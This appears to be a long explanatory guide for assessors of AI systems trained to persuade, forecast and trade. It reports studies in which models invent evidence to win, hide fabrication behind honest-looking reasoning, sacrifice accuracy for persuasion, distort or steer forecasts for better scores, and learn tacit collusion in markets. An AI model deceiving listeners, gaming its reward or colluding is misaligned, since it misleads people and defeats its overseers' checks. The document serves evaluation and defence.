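Wei and colleagues took 100 invented claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training and asked every version of the model whether the claims were true. In one test, they asked outside the trial, showing the model the case and the evidence. In the other, they replayed the trial up to the invented claim and had the judge interrupt with a question that the model was required to answer truthfully.

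Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false. But later versions of the model were worse at recognising them, and all versions did worse in the middle of a trial. The researchers conclude that some of the invented claims are hallucinations, meaning the model itself accepts them as part of the evidence.

The answers given outside the trial support this conclusion better than those given during it. A prosecutor that has just lied to win may keep lying when the judge asks about it, so a wrong answer during the trial would be expected under either explanation. But even outside the trial, the model may have learned to endorse anything that helps the prosecution.

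Another of their experiments weakens confusion as an explanation. The researchers added a training objective that taught the models to recognise invented evidence, using real items, paraphrases, altered items and the models' own inventions. The models' accuracy became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies hardly changed. A model may still fail to apply that ability when writing a speech. Either way, an assessor shouldn't treat a good score on spotting falsehoods as evidence that a model won't use them.

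### What made the prosecutors more honest

Wei and colleagues first defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. In some versions, they also fine-tuned the model on 614 games, written by either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, that contained no misaligned strategies. They then subtracted 0.3 from a game's reward for each type of misaligned strategy it contained.

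| Measure | Misaligned strategies per game (4B / 8B) | Juror's belief shift (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in the prompt, before reinforcement learning | −6.2% / −13.8% | |
| The same, plus the model's own clean games | −19.2% / −27.2% | |
| The same, plus GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −45.1% / −16.4% | |
| Definitions and a penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| Definitions, GPT-5.4-mini's games and a penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

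Models trained using measures without a penalty soon returned to misaligned strategies once training rewarded belief shift alone, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better. In one game, Qwen3-4B listed the prohibited strategies in its reasoning and planned to avoid them, so an assessor who read only the reasoning would have passed it. The model then invented a threatening letter dated 1 November 1849 and described that date as a week before an assault that actually took place two days later, on 3 November.

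The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what the models were rewarded for. It also made them less persuasive than they were under the original reward, which had increased the belief shift by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples recovered some of the lost persuasiveness, perhaps because they gave the models effective honest arguments to build on. With both the examples and the penalty, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

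The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it counted types of strategy rather than individual lies, so inventing more facts after the first added nothing to the deduction. Some lies also still raise the prosecutor's score. Suppose a forged confession takes the juror to 0.95. After the deduction of 0.3, the prosecutor scores 0.65. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a penalised model reached 0.82 after two speeches without inventing a confession, so forging one would have lowered its score. But if the honest evidence would bring the juror only to 0.3, forgery would still raise the score. A fixed penalty is therefore least effective when the honest case is weakest, which is also when the defendant is most likely to be innocent.

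All these percentages depend on one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which played the juror, decided the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the trained models learning what Qwen overlooks. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, but they saw the verdicts before giving their own, and none of the games came from models trained on belief shift alone. The pattern still held when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

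### What moves real people

Real listeners haven't been told to believe everything, so falsehoods may work less well on them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK each discuss politics with one of 19 models. The study, later published in *Science*, covered 707 issues and measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

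The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. A chat model then wrote at least 12 possible replies per turn, and the reward model picked the one to send. With two open Llama models, this method increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. It made an 8-billion-parameter Llama about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

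Fine-tuning the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no significant gain in persuasion. The loss of accuracy came from a selector outside the chat model that chose replies by their predicted persuasiveness. An assessor who tests the chat model without the company's selector would miss that loss.

Among commercial models, the tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy was sometimes much worse. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hasn't said enough about how the versions differed for outsiders to attribute this to any particular reward. Instructions also affected accuracy. When the prompt told the March version to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78%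 under other prompts.

People seem to respond more to the number of claims than to whether they are false. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 points, but the wider data also showed no extra persuasion from inaccurate claims once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

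This incentive is milder than the one in the Old Bailey game, but it can lead to a similar result. If true and false claims persuade equally well, a system that rewards only the outcome rewards both equally. It does favour making more claims, and a model that makes many will run short of true ones it can recall. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across their conditions was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

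Skilled people can't produce as much information in a conversation as an AI model can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in a series of experiments with 6,923 listeners. The models were told to persuade with information but had no special training for it. They changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

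Listeners couldn't tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt the other side had lied, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Customer complaints and satisfaction scores would therefore give a company little warning that its system had started making false claims. Persuasive systems can still be accurate. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

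The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than a control group. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised 6.6 pence more.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Voters' choices of candidate may be harder to change than their views on a policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* experiment in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

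A lasting shift of 1.9 points could still decide a close election if it reached enough people. Reaching them would be difficult for a campaign, because the participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, and few voters would do that unprompted. A company pursuing even a small or short-lived gain can train a persuader to be inaccurate, as Qwen's sales results suggest.

### How to test a persuader

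The assessor should start with a closed set of facts, such as a product specification or a candidate's record, and have the system write from it before and after training. Each claim can then be checked against those facts. Wei and colleagues found that a language model couldn't reliably detect fabrication when simply asked to, but did better when told to list the claims and compare them with numbered evidence. The assessor should count the false claims in each message, because recording only whether there are any would treat a message with one the same as a message with six.

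Detecting a change in how often a rare fault occurs takes a large sample. The assessor would need about 13,000 pitches from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the fault rate from 0.91% to 1.27%. A language model can write that many cheaply, but people should check a sample of both flagged and unflagged pitches without seeing which ones the automatic check flagged.

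An assessor can't establish that the pressure to persuade made a model less accurate just by comparing it with the untrained model, because fine-tuning a model on its own writing may make it less accurate whatever the audience prefers. The assessor can check by training a second copy in the same way on pitches chosen at random. If that copy becomes just as inaccurate, the audience's choices didn't cause the inaccuracy, and changing the reward won't fix it.

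An assessor can look for a learned goal by keeping the trained persuader fixed and changing the listener. If the persuader plays a prosecutor, one juror might believe everything, while another has the evidence list and lowers its estimate of guilt whenever the prosecutor invents something. A persuader that flexibly pursues the goal of being believed should stop inventing evidence once the second juror catches it and look for another way to win, whereas one acting from habit will keep forging confessions even as its reward falls. The flexible persuader is harder to detect because it will be honest whenever it can tell that the listener is able to check its claims. Testing for it therefore requires some listeners who reveal that they have the evidence and others who have it but never reveal this.

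## Judging a system trained to forecast elections and other events

If a forecast can't affect the event, deception shouldn't help a system rewarded for accuracy. This makes forecasting look much safer than persuasion, where a system is rewarded for changing what people choose. But once people read a forecast and act on it, the system may score better by making the event more predictable than by describing it accurately.

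Forecasting systems are also easy to overrate, because one that looks accurate may have had access to the outcomes it was asked to predict. An assessor has to determine whether it did before checking anything else.

### How builders train a forecaster

Many training questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. The market later records the outcome, so each question comes with an answer and a crowd forecast for comparison.

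The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, started with 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each one, they picked a random date when the market was open and retrieved news headlines from before that date. A 14-billion-parameter model received the question and headlines and produced a probability. They trained it on the questions in date order and used each only once, because a second pass would have taught it the answers. In a larger run, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

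The researchers tested the larger run on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts for each. It scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. They also simulated betting one share on every question, adding one cent per share for costs. The model made $52 on $433 staked, a return of about 12%.

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money if it is right often enough when the two disagree. Almost all the model's simulated profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 cents. When the market was confident, the model's bets against it did no better than chance. The simulation also assumed that shares were always available near the last quoted price, which is doubtful in markets with little trading. The profit is good evidence that the model had some information not reflected in prices, but it doesn't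 reliably indicate how much the model would earn in real trading.

Turtel and colleagues' model could use only the headlines it was given, but the model that Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) searches for its own evidence. It can make up to three web searches, read pages and look up economic data before it answers. The researchers used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, 40% of them political, and hid the market prices. On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256.

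A gap of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance, though Afifi and colleagues present it as a win over the leading models they tested. Both models also did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, while the crowd did better, scoring 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers deliberately left out any that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. Training did make the model better calibrated, meaning its probabilities came closer to how often events happened. The trained model also answered nearly every question, up from 79% before training.

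A forecast can score well even when the reasoning behind it is poor. In one published record, the question, dated June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign, found nothing recent and answered 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent score of 0.04, although the model's reasoning was two years out of date.

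*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Every evening, its system collects questions from 72 websites and keeps about 500. The model searches the web and forecasts what will happen the next day. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their answers. Three small open models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration over eight days of training. The model can't have read the answers beforehand, but Han and colleagues didn't block prediction-market sites, so some of the improvement could come from learning to look up the odds.

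### How well AI forecasts politics

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some sets contain more questions with obvious answers. Comparing each model with the market on the same questions is more useful. Turtel and colleagues' model scored 0.039 worse than the market, and Afifi and colleagues' scored 0.065 worse.

Figures for politics alone are scarce. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without news or search tools. On political questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the models scored between 0.165 and 0.220. Each model answered at most 64 of these, so the differences between their scores mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best, but its training data run to January 2026, so it may have learned some of the answers.

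Across all subjects, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored about 0.216. Newer versions were no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies from 2024 that reported accuracy close to that of expert forecasters. Critics then found that samples were too small, that some questions had been settled before the models' training ended, and that search results included articles from after the event. In a more careful test that summer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.122, where lower is better, compared with 0.121 for the general public's combined forecast and 0.096 for expert forecasters.

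On this evidence, AI models' forecasts of political events contain useful information, but market prices are better forecasts where they exist. None of these tests included the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

An assessor should always ask whether a forecaster could see the market price, because a system that copies the price will look accurate without adding any information. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd's score. Hiding the price worsened the leading commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest improvement from training.

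### Simulating the voters

Another way to forecast an election is to simulate the electorate. The forecaster gives a language model thousands of short profiles, such as one of a retired nurse in Ohio who voted Republican last time, and asks how each person would vote. The forecaster then weights the answers to match the population. Campaigns can use the same method to test messages.

Simulated audiences are better suited to comparing messages than to forecasting vote shares. A comparison only requires ranking the messages correctly, and El and Zou's findings in that area carried over to real people. An election forecast requires accurate vote shares, because in a close race a two-point error can be enough to get the winner wrong.

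Adding more simulated voters doesn't correct a language model's errors about how people vote. A random sample of 10,000 real voters has a margin of error of about one point. If a single language model simulates all 10,000 and underestimates a party's rural support by four points, the error affects every rural profile, but the result still looks precise to within a point. The forecast also depends on an estimate of who will turn out, and it won't reflect a scandal that broke after the model's training unless someone supplies the news.

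How the forecaster describes the voters also matters, as El and Zou found when they varied the description of their simulated audience. Testing the method on past elections doesn't help much, because a model that simulates the voters of 2024 was probably trained on text that reports how they voted.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ and a system forecasts $p$. Its expected Brier score, or expected loss, is

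$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures the forecast's error and is zero only when $p = q$. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how uncertain the event is, and it is largest for a coin flip. If the forecast can't affect the event, the system can't change $q(1-q)$, so the honest forecast gives the lowest loss. A scoring rule with this property is *strictly proper*.

Training on a proper scoring rule can still produce dishonest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model forecasts 0.9 in one attempt and 1.0 in another. The forecast of 1.0 scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so 0.9 has the lower expected loss (0.09 compared with 0.10). But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the better of two attempts always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. The forecast of 1.0 scores better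 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

Turtel and colleagues found that with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share fell to 7.9%. An assessor therefore needs to read the update rule as well as the reward.

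### When a forecast changes the event

Suppose a website publishes a probability $p$ that a candidate will win, and publishing it changes the candidate's true chance to $0.3 + 0.5p$, perhaps because donors prefer to back a likely winner. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, since $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. A forecast that is still accurate after people react to it is called a *fixed point*. The expected squared error of this one is 0.24.

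If the website publishes 1.0, the candidate's true chance rises to 0.8. The forecast is then wrong by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to the expected loss. But the result is also more certain, which cuts $q(1-q)$ from 0.24 to 0.16, so the expected loss is only 0.20. In this example, a forecast of $p$ has an expected loss of $0.3 - 0.1p$, so every increase in the forecast improves the score.

The example is a case of the "drift" model, which *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses to study forecasts that affect what they predict. Chan's formula also shows how the best-scoring forecast depends on the strength of the influence. In each row of this table, the accurate forecast is 0.60.

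| Rise in the true chance when the forecast rises by 10 points | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 3 points | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4 points | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 5 points | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Weak influence distorts the forecast by less than an ordinary forecasting error. The problem becomes serious when many people act on one forecast.

When a forecast affects the result, a system can also score better by understating the favourite's chance. Chan imagines a forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home, which makes the race closer. Suppose the favourite would have an 80% chance if the forecast kept nobody at home. In Chan's model, a forecast of about 73% would be accurate, but one of about 68% would score best. Publishing 68% keeps more supporters voting and raises the true chance to 76%. An assessor who looks only for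 overconfidence would miss this understatement.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that these examples aren't unusual. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only accurate forecast isn't the best-scoring one. If the relationship between forecasts and events varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it expresses complete certainty. The paper also shows that, for yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, the error is at most half the strength of the forecast's influence. In the election example, the limit is 25 points and the actual error is 20.

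For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the builders know the maximum strength of the forecast's influence, they can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like. But every such rule makes the penalties for mistakes extremely uneven. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near 67% and a few cents for an equally large mistake near 50%. A model trained on such a rule could become much worse at forecasting in the range where the penalties are small.

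With three or more outcomes, such as a race between three candidates, no proper scoring rule can do this. The best-scoring forecast can still be wrong, and when forecasts only weakly influence the outcome, the possible error grows at least in proportion to that influence. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

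Accuracy also doesn't always determine which forecast an AI should make. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an AI trained to minimize it has no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

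### Ways to remove the incentive

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed one remedy for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. The builders seal a random share of the forecasts until the event is over and reward the system only for those. In the election example, if the candidate's chance of winning is 0.6 when no forecast is published, the system does best by answering 0.6, because published forecasts don't affect its reward. But readers want to know what will happen after they have read the forecast, which may differ from what the system predicted.

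Oesterheld and colleagues consider another remedy, which is to hold the outcomes fixed during training and measure how much better a different forecast would have scored on them. This difference is called *regret*. If the website publishes 1.0 and the candidate wins 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.20. A forecast of 0.8 would have had an average loss of 0.16 on the same results, so the regret is 0.04. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.8, which lowers the true chance to 0.7. Further rounds move the forecast to 0.7, then 0.65, approaching 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret approaches zero over time if and only if average forecasting error does.

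This kind of training doesn't select a fixed point based on its consequences. In the bank example, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. The system may therefore cause a bank run without aiming for one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies forecasters that advise on a decision. Suppose a campaign can choose between two strategies, one with a 50% chance of winning and one with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the campaign picks the better strategy and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better strategy has only a 20% chance, the campaign picks the worse one, and the forecaster's honest 25% forecast for that strategy has a lower expected loss of about 0.19. The campaign never tries the better strategy, so it doesn't discover the lie.

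Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and subtracting the average of the others' scores from each one's own. A forecaster then gains nothing by pushing the campaign towards a more predictable strategy, because that makes everyone's forecast easier. Hudson proves that the forecasters will give honest advice about the best option if the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of direct competition can guarantee such advice.

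The same idea works in the election example. Suppose the website publishes the average of two forecasts, 0.6 from an honest system and 1.0 from one that exaggerates. The published figure is 0.8, so the true chance is 0.7. The honest system wins the contest because its expected loss is 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the other.

Hudson tested the method only in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. There it prevented models from learning to steer decisions and removed the behaviour from models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

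Chan suggests audits, with a penalty that grows as the forecast moves away from the honest one. In the election example, where the honest forecast is 0.6, a penalty of $(p-0.6)^2$ lowers the best-scoring forecast from 1.0 to 0.65. But an auditor must already know the honest forecast to calculate this penalty, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one.

### When the incentive is real

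Training on past events provides no incentive to influence them, so neither Turtel and colleagues' model nor Afifi and colleagues' model had one. Live training makes influence possible in principle, but only if people see the forecasts and react to them. A forecast can't change tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, which is one of Han and colleagues' example questions.

Han and colleagues' training method has a further safeguard against rewarding the model for influencing events. The model makes four attempts at each question, and GRPO compares them using the same outcome, much as regret does. Even if publishing one attempt changed the event, all four would face the changed outcome, so none would gain an advantage from the change.

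The way a company chooses between versions can undo this protection. Suppose it publishes forecasts from an honest version in some races and an exaggerating version in others, then keeps the one with the better Brier score. In the election example, the exaggerating version scores better, with 0.20 against 0.24. This is the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about, and it can favor exaggeration even if each version learned only from past events.

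Hudson describes another way a forecasting model could come to steer events. Training on historical questions could teach a model to report probabilities, or to choose whichever forecast it predicts will score best. Both goals produce the same answers about past events. They would produce different answers only after release, if the model can detect that people will act on its forecasts. Nobody would have rewarded the model for steering, so this would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

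A forecaster that also trades has a more direct incentive to influence the election. Suppose it buys 10,000 contracts on the candidate at 60 cents and then publishes a forecast of 1.0, which raises the candidate's chance from 0.6 to 0.8. The expected value of its contracts rises by $2,000. Unlike the Brier score, this profit depends on which side wins, so the system gains by helping the side it has bet on.

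Nobody has yet shown that a deployed AI forecaster steered an outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that existing evaluations "do not yet establish reflexive effects", the effects of forecasts on the events they predict. Some of those evaluations replay historical markets, where such effects can't occur, so finding none there isn't evidence of safety. The case for concern rests on mathematics and small simulations, and an assessor should say so.

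### Checking for leaked answers

The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. If waiting for the outcomes would take too long, the assessor should use only events settled after the model's training data ends, and check this date separately for every model. The test questions should also come after all the training questions.

Search tools need their own controls, because a page with an old date may contain newer text. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff and had another language model check the remaining results for leaks. Turtel and colleagues also addressed the bias created by questions that resolve early. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and the answer is already known in June, the answer is probably yes. They therefore tested only on questions that were originally due to close before they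 built the dataset.

An assessor can also give the model false news. Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters on invented articles that point to the opposite of what happened, so that models learn to use evidence instead of memory. The same articles would make a good test. If a model's forecast for the candidate who actually won stays at 95% after it reads a week of convincing reports that she has withdrawn, the model is probably remembering the result.

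### Checking for overconfidence

The assessor checks calibration by sorting the forecasts into groups and comparing the average forecast in each group with how often the events in that group happened. The average gap is the *expected calibration error*. In Afifi and colleagues' test, training reduced it from 0.185 to 0.128. With 265 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.07 by chance, so small differences between models may be due to chance too.

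The assessor should report the system's Brier score as well as its calibration, because a system that always gives the overall frequency of "yes" is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which events are more likely. The report should compare the system's Brier score with the scores of that constant forecast and the market price.

Evaluators can find some errors before the outcome is known. For example, the probabilities that a candidate withdraws before April, withdraws later or never withdraws should add up to 100%. Lee and colleagues report that language models often fail such consistency tests. Longer reasoning does not always improve calibration. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models were more overconfident on prediction-market questions. They also cite evidence that the network's activity often largely determines the forecast before the model writes any reasoning.

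### Checking for influence

The assessor should first find out who sees the forecasts, whether later training uses the results, how the company chooses between versions, and whether the system or its owner has bets on the events. If nobody outside the company sees the forecasts and the system doesn't trade, influence is unlikely to be the problem.

A simple behavioural test is to give the system the same question and news twice, saying once that the forecast will be published and once that it will stay sealed until after the event. A difference doesn't prove that the system is steering the outcome, because publication may change the odds and an honest forecast should allow for that. Lower accuracy in the forecasts the system expects to be public would be much more suspicious. The network's internal activity may also help, since Xu and colleagues cite work in which probabilities read from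 it were better calibrated than those the model stated. If the internal estimate is 80% and the published forecast is 100%, the assessor should check whether the gap disappears when the forecast is sealed.

To measure how its forecasts affect events, the company has to publish some and seal others at random. In the election example, the candidate would win 80% of the time after a published forecast of 1.0 and 60% after a sealed one. About 80 races in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. If publication raised the chance only from 60% to 62%, the assessor would need more than 9,000 races in each group, and no country holds that many comparable elections. For national elections, it is more practical to measure the forecast's effect on voters or donors, by showing it to a random group of them and recording whether they turn out or give money.

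## Judging whether trading systems have learned to collude

Unlike a system that only forecasts events, a trading system buys and sells based on its forecasts, and its own orders change the price it gets. When several such systems learn in one market, each can earn more if they all trade less aggressively than competitors normally would. An assessor who finds suspiciously high profits has to work out whether the systems are deterring each other from trading more aggressively or have each just learned to trade too cautiously.

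### How a trading system earns its reward

For a single trade, a typical reward is

$$r = x(v-p) - \text{costs} - c \times \text{risk},$$

where $x$ is the number of units the system buys (negative if it sells), $p$ is the price and $v$ is what the asset turns out to be worth. Costs include exchange fees. Builders often measure risk by the variance of the profit, and they choose $c$ to set how much it matters.

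Suppose a system expects a £10.00 share to rise to £10.05 and buys 1,000 of them, paying fees of 2p a share. If it gets them all at £10.00, it makes £30 after fees. But if its own buying raises the average price it pays to £10.03, it makes only £20 before fees and nothing after them. This effect of an order on the price is called *price impact*, and because of it a system learns to place smaller orders even if it has no competitors.

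A trading system rarely knows who else is trading, so it has to work out what others are doing from prices and *order flow*, which is everyone's buy orders minus their sell orders. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, had language models trade using a table of recent periods that listed the asset's value, the model's own order, the total order flow, the price and the profit. In one line of their sample prompt, the trader had ordered 0.50 units and the total flow was 0.87, so everyone else had ordered 0.37. The trader couldn't tell how much of that came from a competitor rather than from people trading at random. With enough such records, though, a system can learn how the rest of the market tends to react to its orders. This gives it a narrow model of human behavior, which is partly a model of other machines in a market full of trading programs.

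### Two traders in a Kyle market

Researchers study collusion between traders using a market model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, informed traders hide their orders among those of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*).

Each period, the informed traders learn the asset's value $v$, where zero stands for its usual price. A market maker, who takes the other side of every trade, sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at $\lambda$ times that total. Take two informed traders and a price impact $\lambda$ of 0.471. If they order $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ per unit of value, the first trader's average profit is

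$$\pi_1 = \beta_1\,[\,1 - 0.471(\beta_1 + \beta_2)\,].$$

| | Orders per unit of value | Average price when $v = 1$ | Average profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.236 and 0.236 |
| Both keep to a cartel | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.265 and 0.265 |
| The first trader cheats | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.298 and 0.199 |

Competing traders each order 0.71 because neither can earn more by changing its order if the other doesn't. A cartel orders 1.06 in total, the same as a single trader would, and splits it. Each member then earns 12.5% more than under competition, and the price moves only halfway to the true value, so others can learn less from it about what the asset is worth.

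Each trader in the cartel can gain by cheating. If one orders 0.53, the other does best by ordering 0.80, which raises its profit from 0.265 to 0.298 and leaves its partner with 0.199. Only the threat of punishment can stop this. If the partner responds by ordering 0.71 in every later period, the cheater gains 0.033 once and then loses 0.029 in each period that follows. When each period counts $g$ times as much as the one before, cheating is unprofitable if $g$ is above 0.53. A trader trained to count only the current period's profit has no reason not to cheat.

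Economists call it *tacit collusion* when competitors restrain themselves this way without an agreement. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover two programs that never communicated.

Punishing cheating also requires detecting it, which is hard in this market. When $v$ is 1, cheating raises the total order by only 0.27, while the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1. A trader that punishes whenever the total reaches its average level under cheating will punish in half of the periods in which its partner cheats, and in about 40% of those in which its partner doesn't.

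Traders may also order the cartel's amount without colluding, for example because their reward penalizes risk. Suppose the reward deducts 1.06 times the variance that noise traders add to a trader's profit. Two competing traders would then each order exactly 0.53 per unit of value and earn 0.265 before the deduction. Their orders, prices and profits would match a perfect cartel's, even though neither would respond if the other traded more.

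### High profits with and without punishment

Concern that learning programs might collude began with pricing. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published experiments in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs learned to keep prices high and to punish a firm that undercut the others, although nobody had programmed them to do either. Other economists have since argued that some of these high prices are by-products of how the programs learn.

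Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of programs, each trained for 2.5 million periods. Profits were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the first firm lost money. But the programs also started a price war when a rival *raised* its price, which gives a cartel no reason to retaliate. The programs seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual price.

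In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several informed Q-learning traders into an extended version of the Kyle model of financial markets. The traders remembered only the previous period's value and price. Under a wide range of conditions, they earned more than competition would allow, but for two very different reasons.

In markets with little noise and prices that didn't closely track the asset's value, the programs learned a *price-trigger strategy*. They traded cautiously while the price stayed near the level that cautious trading produces, and aggressively after it moved far from that level. Aggressive trading reduced everyone's profits, so it worked as a punishment.

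In noisier markets, or where prices tracked value closely, the programs learned no such strategy. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders couldn't sustain a cartel by punishment in such markets. The programs earned high profits anyway because of a flaw in how they learned, known as *over-pruning*. A Q-learning program mostly chooses the order with the highest estimated reward. If an order does badly a few times by chance, its estimate falls and the program stops using it, so the estimate never recovers. If an order does well by chance, the program keeps using it, and further results gradually correct its estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially for large orders, because their profits vary most.

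This can easily happen in the two-trader market. When the rival orders 0.71 and the value is 1, ordering 0.71 earns on average only 0.015 more than ordering 0.53. But noise typically moves the profit from the larger order by 0.33 in a single period, over twenty times that advantage. If the noise leads all the programs to drop their larger orders, they all earn more.

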